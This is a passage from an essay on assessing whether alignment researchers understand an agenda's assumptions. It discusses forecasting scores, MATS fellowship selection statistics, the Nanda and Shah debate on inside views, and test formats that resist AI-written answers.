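A good forecast would give a probability for each response and say what that probability depends on. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) seems to strengthen the first response, because it points out that a misalignment rate depends on the judge, the cut-off and the choice of questions. That makes it risky to compare 4.5% in one study with 4% in another. An applicant who predicts only that the proponent will ask for more research has given a forecast that would fit any result.

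The original finding has also become less secure. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is considerably more brittle than earlier papers implied. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. The reactions from February 2025 were based on the evidence available then, so an examiner who used them as an answer key now would be marking applicants against opinions that may have since changed.

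### Forecasting loyalties

An applicant who knows who defends what, but not why, could still do quite well on most of the results an examiner is likely to choose. Someone can also understand a subject and predict people badly, like the physics instructors in Maries and Singh's study. So a poor Brier score is fairly weak evidence that an applicant doesn't understand the agenda if she gives good reasons for her predictions.

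One precaution is to compare the applicant with a rule that uses no arguments, such as always giving the proponents' usual rate of claiming support. Her skill is then

1 − (her Brier score / the rule's Brier score).

The forecaster who scored 0.05 has a skill of about 0.72 relative to someone who always said 75%. A skill of zero would mean she knew nothing useful beyond the usual rate. The examiner could also set a harder comparison by asking a colleague who knows the proponents socially but has never worked on the agenda to make the same forecasts.

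The examiner can also replace real proponents with an imaginary one, such as someone who is 90% sure that concepts are directions, 40% sure that autoencoders recover a model's own concepts, and interested only in discovering problems that nobody anticipated. The applicant has to predict how this person would react to a new result. She can't rely on anyone's reputation, so she has to reason from the assumptions. The drawback is that there is no real reaction to compare her prediction with, so the examiner has to judge her reasoning instead.

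An agenda's proponents sometimes defend their method whatever the results. An applicant who expects them to follow their own argument will then score badly because she takes it more seriously than they do. It therefore helps to ask applicants both what the proponents will say and what they should say given their assumptions. An applicant who predicts that the proponents will dismiss a result and explains why that would be a mistake has shown more understanding than one who only predicts the dismissal correctly.

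### When proponents disagree or change their minds

Proponents of the same agenda will often react differently, and this puts a limit on anyone's score. If a share s of them concede, and the applicant gives a probability f that a randomly chosen one will, her expected Brier score is

s(1 − s) + (f − s)².

Only the second part depends on her forecast. When four out of five proponents concede, the best forecast is 80%, which scores 0.16 on average. When they are evenly split, the best expected score is 0.25, the same score that someone who knows nothing can get by always forecasting 50%. The examiner can avoid penalising her for the proponents' disagreement by scoring only (f − s)², the squared distance between her forecast and the share who conceded.

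If an agenda has only one proponent, the examiner can't measure what share of proponents react a given way. The examiner can instead show him the same results a month later, without his earlier answers. If he reverses his answer on a third of them, the applicant's wrong predictions may be due more to his inconsistency than to her misunderstanding of the agenda.

Understanding proponents' argument is a better way to predict when they will change their minds than knowing their loyalties. In 2024, a forecaster who knew only that DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in autoencoders would have expected the team to keep defending them, and would have been wrong within a year. If she had also known that the team needed autoencoders to outperform simpler tools, she could have said in advance which results would make it change course, even if she thought those results unlikely.

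Proponents sometimes change their minds for reasons unrelated to the result. A proponent may have moved to another job, read a different paper that week, or been persuaded over lunch. The examiner can ask the proponent what changed, and leave the item out if the reason isn't on the page the applicant saw.

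## Whether test scores track research ability, and what AI assistance changes

A test of whether researchers understand an agenda's assumptions could be useless because it might not measure understanding, or because understanding might make little difference to research. To find out whether a short test measures understanding, a tester could compare its scores with how the same people do in several hours of questioning about unfamiliar cases, run by people who haven't seen the scores. Finding out whether understanding matters would take much longer. A fellowship could test everyone it admits and, two years later, ask outside researchers to rate what each person chose to work on and how they handled ambiguous results. It would have to hide the scores from mentors, who might otherwise give the best projects to the fellows who scored well.

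No study like this seems to exist in alignment. The closest data come from admissions to a fellowship, and they are far from the ideal.

### Admissions to the MATS fellowship

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) places people with experienced mentors for 10 to 12 weeks of AI safety research. MATS (2026) is a set of 31 analyses, dated 10 May and with no named author, of how the fellowship selects people, mainly for its summer 2026 cohort. The cohort size in the analyses, 120 fellows and 100 mentors, matches the one on MATS's own site, and their selection figures are consistent with the rate of about 4–7% in MATS's advice to applicants. Neither page mentions the analyses, and MATS doesn't seem to have publicly confirmed the detailed figures.

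About 2,200 people applied. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short, and language models then graded the rest. Applicants for empirical research, the largest group, got a composite score weighted 50% on research skills, 35% on technical execution and 15% on soft skills. Roughly the top 600 went on to apply to streams, which are mentors or groups of mentors with a shared agenda. Each stream ranked the applicants it wanted, and MATS made about 120 offers.

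In empirical research, 791 applicants reached the streams, including people who got through by other routes. Of these, 393 took a test of research taste, meaning judgement about what research is worth doing. They evaluated an invented research direction involving nanobots. The test didn't cover any real agenda's assumptions, but as with the better versions of the four checks, nobody could have read the answer beforehand.

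MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares the scores with whether at least one stream ranked the applicant. It uses a statistic called AUC, short for area under the curve. If you pick one ranked and one unranked applicant at random,

AUC = P(the ranked one scored higher) + ½ · P(they scored the same).

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means that every ranked applicant outscored every unranked one. Suppose two ranked applicants scored 60 and 52, and three unranked ones scored 55, 48 and 45. The ranked applicant scored higher in five of the six possible pairs of one ranked and one unranked applicant, so the AUC is about 0.83.

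The research-taste test had an AUC of 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 0.69) for predicting the streams' choices, and the composite score had an AUC of 0.62 for the same people. A single exercise therefore predicted those choices about as well as the whole marked application, but neither predicted them well. In more than a third of pairs of one ranked and one unranked applicant, the ranked applicant did not have the higher test score. According to MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships*, ranked applicants averaged 54.2 and the others 50.4.

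The test and the composite had a correlation of only 0.03, so using both should help. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* estimates that adding the test raised the AUC by 0.045, but the confidence interval runs from −0.005 to 0.095, so the real gain could be zero. MATS apparently still thinks research taste is worth testing, because it planned to assess it before mentors saw the applications for its winter 2027 cohort.

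### The applicants who misused AI

The markers also gave each applicant a label, and used a separate one for people they believed had misused AI tools.

| Label | Applicants | Average score | Ranked by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 12% |
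| Cheated | 24 | 64.2 | 12% |

The top label was some evidence that an applicant was ranked, though this does not show that the applicant understood the material. About 25% of ranked applicants had the label, compared with 10% of unranked ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.5 for being ranked.

The last row matters most for designing a test. The 24 applicants flagged for AI misuse scored as well as the top group, so a panel that looked only at scores would have treated them as some of its best candidates. Yet streams ranked only three of them (12%). Mentors may have seen the flag, in which case the low rate reflects how they treat people they believe have cheated. It is evidence that mentors can detect weak applicants for themselves only if they hadn't seen the flag. The flag also covers only applicants who were caught, so anyone who used AI more carefully is in one of the other rows,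 probably near the top.

Mentors may also have seen the scores, in which case some of the 0.63 AUC just reflects mentors taking the test into account. The test was optional, and those who took it already had higher composite scores than those who didn't (2.68 against 2.25). Streams ranked 26% of them, compared with 11% of the rest. The analysis treats this self-selection as a reason to think the AUC is too high, but it could equally be too low, because many of the weakest applicants, who are usually the easiest to tell apart from strong ones, didn't take the test.

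The biggest limitation is that a mentor's ranking doesn't measure understanding. A mentor might rank an applicant highly because she writes excellent code or has worked with his colleagues. Mentors may also disagree a lot about the same applicant, as safety researchers did about research proposals in the TASTE study.

### Agreement, experience and mentors' ratings

One question on the application sounds closer to a test of understanding. It asked applicants to rank several risks from AI, and MATS scored how well their order matched a reference order, from 0 to 100. MATS called this a theory-of-change score, with "theory of change" meaning an account of how work is supposed to lead to a good outcome. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that streams ranked 3.8% of the applicants who scored in the lowest fifth and 15.1% of those who scored in the highest fifth.

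This is a useful screen, but it measures agreement with people at MATS. An applicant could get full marks by working out what they tend to believe, without knowing why they believe it. An applicant who understood the arguments but had good reasons to order the risks differently would lose marks.

Experience was a weaker predictor, and the number of kinds of AI safety activity an applicant listed, such as courses and research programmes, predicted almost nothing. The table compares AUCs for all applicants with AUCs for the 791 who reached the streams, excluding any of the 791 without a score.

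| Measure | All applicants | Those who reached the streams |
|---|---|---|
| Composite score (empirical applicants) | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Agreement with the reference order | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Years involved in AI safety | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Kinds of activity listed | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Research-taste test | | 0.63 |
| Coding test | | 0.61 |

The composite's 0.82 overstates how well it predicts the streams' choices, because MATS used the composite to decide which applicants reached the streams, and a stream can't rank someone it never considers. MATS acknowledges this in *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* Any test used to screen applicants for a panel will seem to predict the panel's final choices, even if it doesn't measure anything useful.

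Mentors' ratings of fellows during the programme would be a better outcome measure than rankings. The summer 2026 cohort had no ratings when the analyses appeared, but four earlier cohorts did. For the latest three, MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that a formula based on applications accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. The accompanying text gives the share as below 25%, which is wrong for two of the three cohorts, so the tables are safer to rely on than the summaries. With only 55 to 67 fellows in each cohort, the formula was probably fitting some noise, and the true shares may be lower.

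The coding test results are a reason for caution about the research-taste result. Over three cohorts, the coding test predicted who was admitted, with AUCs between 0.70 and 0.78, but its correlation with mentors' later ratings was about zero. One reason may be that nearly everyone admitted had done well on it, which left little variation in scores. Still, evidence that a test predicts selection isn't evidence that it predicts performance, and the research-taste test has only been shown to predict selection, which is the easier of the two.

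Anthropic and OpenAI run a joint stream with a five-hour research engineering test, which they designed without reference to MATS's scoring. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a correlation of 0.05 between the composite and scores on this test among the 87 people who completed it. The result is no evidence that the composite works, and only weak evidence that it's useless, because these applicants had also come through several rounds of selection.

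MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor explained 60–69% of the variation in mentors' ratings of fellows on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and commitment to the mission. The knowledge rating therefore overlaps too much with the others to be a good check on whether a test of understanding works. Fellows who are good at one of these things may be good at all of them. Or mentors who are impressed by a fellow's experiments may assume that she also understands why they matter, a mistake that a test of understanding should catch.

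A single new cohort wouldn't settle much either. Suppose outside researchers judged half of 120 fellows to be strong, and a test of understanding predicted those judgments with an AUC of 0.63. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.53 to 0.73, which barely excludes 0.5, the AUC expected from random guessing.

### Whether good research needs an inside view

Even a perfect test of understanding would be a poor way to choose researchers if they could do good work without that understanding. Nanda thinks people in AI safety often overrate inside views, and says he knows people who do great safety work without one. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that he could think of such people working under mentors who had an inside view. But he couldn't immediately think of anyone who did great independent safety research without one, except possibly among people who forecast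 when AGI will arrive.

Shah explains why with an expert called Alice and a newcomer called Bob. Bob asks Alice what he should work on, and she says "robustness". She has a detailed picture of what could go wrong with AI and which kinds of robustness would help, but very little of it fits into one word. Bob starts a project and probably improves robustness in some way that does nothing for alignment. Shah puts his chance of making valuable progress at perhaps 1%. If Bob instead picks a topic he has thought through for himself, the chance might be 50%, even if Alice is right that robustness matters more. Bob should follow her advice only if

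0.01 · (value of progress on robustness) > 0.5 · (value of progress on his own topic),

which means that robustness has to be more than 50 times as valuable.

The probabilities are illustrative, and the argument is sensitive to them. If Bob had a 10% chance with robustness, it would need to be only five times as valuable. Shah also points out that Bob might do better still by carrying out Alice's agenda with her as his mentor, since she could correct him whenever he drifted towards the wrong kind of robustness.

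Nanda broadly agreed, and said he would give different advice to people trying to do independent research. So the disagreement was smaller than it first appeared, and mostly depends on who makes the decisions. A newcomer who trains autoencoders for a mentor can rely on the mentor's reasons for a while, but a funder who gives her a year's salary to work alone has much more reason to test her.

They also differed over what counts as understanding. Nanda said he could see why someone would expect AGI soon if current scaling trends continue, without knowing why people expect them to continue. He was comfortable saying he understood the view fairly well but couldn't evaluate it. Shah would say Nanda didn't understand that part of the view, but thought the difference was mostly semantic. A marker can avoid this question by recording which step the writer has taken on trust.

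Shah suggested a lower standard for people in policy or community building. They should understand the arguments "well enough that they can respond sensibly to novel questions". The harder versions of the four checks test for roughly this, so even his lower standard would rule out someone who had only memorised the arguments.

In the discussion of his post *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd agreed with a critic that more and more mentors care mainly about how well someone executes research, usually in machine learning, and less about their knowledge of AI safety strategy. He considered this "a feature, not a bug". The critic also claimed that half of the people finishing a MATS programme couldn't really say why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd, whom The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* introduces as co-executive director of MATS, thought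 this was false, going by his own experience. Someone who had been a fellow in two cohorts found the claim "somewhat true", having met a few people who had apparently never thought much about existential risk, but believed that most fellows were very concerned about it.

What mentors want also depends on their field. On the MATS site, the interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy says he can steer a fellow's project more easily than he can teach someone to work fast. A mentor in agent foundations, a mathematical field that studies when people could justifiably trust an AI system, warns that a strong mathematician without philosophical depth might struggle to see which assumptions are useful. A test of understanding would probably predict the second mentor's choices better than Conmy's.

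Employers may come to care more about understanding as AI systems take over execution. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Most technical organisations still wanted people who could run experiments quickly on an existing agenda, but a majority expected people who create new research directions to become more valuable within two years. Interviewees also said that a three-month fellowship is often too short to show whether someone is independent or works well only under close supervision. If so, mentors' ratings after three months are weak evidence of ability at the kind of research for which Shah thinks an inside view matters most.

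### Test formats when an AI system can write the answers

AI assistance can ruin a test that used to work. In the earlier example with 40 applicants who understood and 60 imitators, a strict check passed 70% of those who understood and 10% of the imitators, so 82% of those who passed understood. Now suppose that half the imitators submit an AI system's answers, and 90% of those answers pass. Half of the imitators then pass overall, the likelihood ratio drops from 7 to 1.4, and only 48% of the applicants who pass understand.

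Software that detects AI-written text doesn't make written answers as good a sign of ability as they were before AI assistance. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that a detector called Pangram judged at least one answer to be AI-generated for 772 of 2,104 applicants (37%). These applicants did somewhat worse, but the detector's scores predicted rankings with an AUC of only 0.57. The detector can also wrongly flag people who write in a second language and use AI only to tidy up their prose. MATS now bans applicants from using language models for any part of an application unless a form or test explicitly allows it.

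*Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, by Anthropic engineer Tristan Hume, describes a take-home test in which more than 1,000 candidates have tried to make a program run faster on a simulated chip. Hume allowed AI tools from the start because engineers use them at work. By May 2025, most candidates would have done better by handing the whole test to Claude. Claude Opus 4 then beat nearly every human who had worked within the four-hour limit.

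Hume found the point where Opus 4 started to struggle and made it the start of a new, two-hour version of the test. That version lasted several months, until Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human score. He next tried a realistic problem based on one of the trickiest he had solved at work, and Opus 4.5 solved that too, probably because many engineers have written about similar problems. He then made up puzzles with a tiny and very unusual set of instructions, and Opus 4.5 failed. The puzzles worked because they resembled nothing the model had seen, but Hume was sorry to lose the resemblance to the job that had made the original test work.

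This is a problem for tests on alignment agendas, since language models have presumably read most of what proponents have published. An examiner could follow Hume and invent stranger and stranger cases, but eventually the answers would reveal little about whether the researcher understands the real agenda. Anthropic has also replaced Opus 4.5 since then, and Hume wondered how long the puzzles would last. A take-home test is still a good way for a researcher to test herself, because she has no reason to cheat.

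Supervised writing keeps most of the advantages of a take-home test and prevents applicants from using AI. Applicants sit in a room for an hour with a locked-down computer, or a pen, and reconstruct an agenda's argument or name an observation that would count against it. One supervisor can watch 20 people. Applicants can still pass by memorising material that happens to fit the questions, and slow writers are at a disadvantage. The examiner also can't ask what a vague sentence meant.

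In live questioning, the examiner can follow a vague answer with a more precise question, and can change a premise as soon as the applicant commits to a conclusion. The questioning needs to happen in person, because an applicant on a video call can read an AI system's answers from a second screen. The marks also depend more on the examiner. If mentors who have worked with someone for three months give nearly the same mark for everything, an examiner who has spent 25 minutes with a confident speaker may too. Writing down a mark for each answer before asking the next question should help a little.

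An examiner can also ask an applicant to defend a text she has already submitted. Universities face a similar problem with applicants who send in research projects, and one admissions official told Fortune (2025) that the question is whether the applicant can "claim this research intellectually". Suppose an applicant has written that autoencoders find concepts nobody chose in advance, so a safety team should train both autoencoders and probes. The examiner could then ask, "You retrain your autoencoder from a different random starting point and get a completely different list of latents. Which of your sentences would you change?"

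An applicant who understands her own text will pick the claim that autoencoders find concepts, because the model hasn't changed and two very different lists can't both be the concepts it uses. She will also notice that her criticism of probes still holds. An applicant who submitted an AI system's text may well suggest training more autoencoders and averaging the results, which is sensible but doesn't answer the question.

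A defence doesn't show who wrote the text, but that may not matter. An applicant could have an AI system draft the argument, spend a weekend working out why each step is there, and then defend it well. She would have broken the rules if the panel banned AI, but she would understand the argument. A defence is a weaker test when the applicant has rehearsed with an AI system playing the examiner, so the questions should depend on the details of the applicant's text.

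Live formats take more examiner time, though perhaps less than panels fear. The times below are guesses for one examiner. The figure of 400 is roughly the number of people who took the research-taste test.

| Format | Who can still pass without understanding | Examiner's minutes per applicant | Hours for 400 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-home writing | Anyone with a good enough AI system | 15 to mark | 100 |
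| Supervised writing | Memorisers, if the questions are predictable | 15 to mark, 3 to supervise | 120 |
| Live questioning | People who have heard the questions from earlier applicants | 25 to question, 5 for notes | 200 |
| Defence of a submitted text | People who have rehearsed the likely questions | 15 to read, 20 to question, 5 for notes | 267 |

A panel could have all 400 applicants write under supervision and then ask the best 100 to defend what they wrote. The examiners would already have read those texts, so each defence would take another 25 minutes. The total would be about 162 hours, or just over an hour and a half for each of 100 mentors. A second examiner at each defence would add about 42 hours.

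AI systems can do some of the marking, but the MATS data suggest that they are better at ruling people out than at choosing them. Language models advised on which applicants suited which streams. The streams almost never ranked applicants the models advised rejecting, but they ranked only about 3% of those the models advised advancing. Mentors may have seen the advice, which could have influenced their rankings. If the pattern holds up, a panel could let a model discard the weakest scripts and spend its time questioning the people who wrote the good ones.
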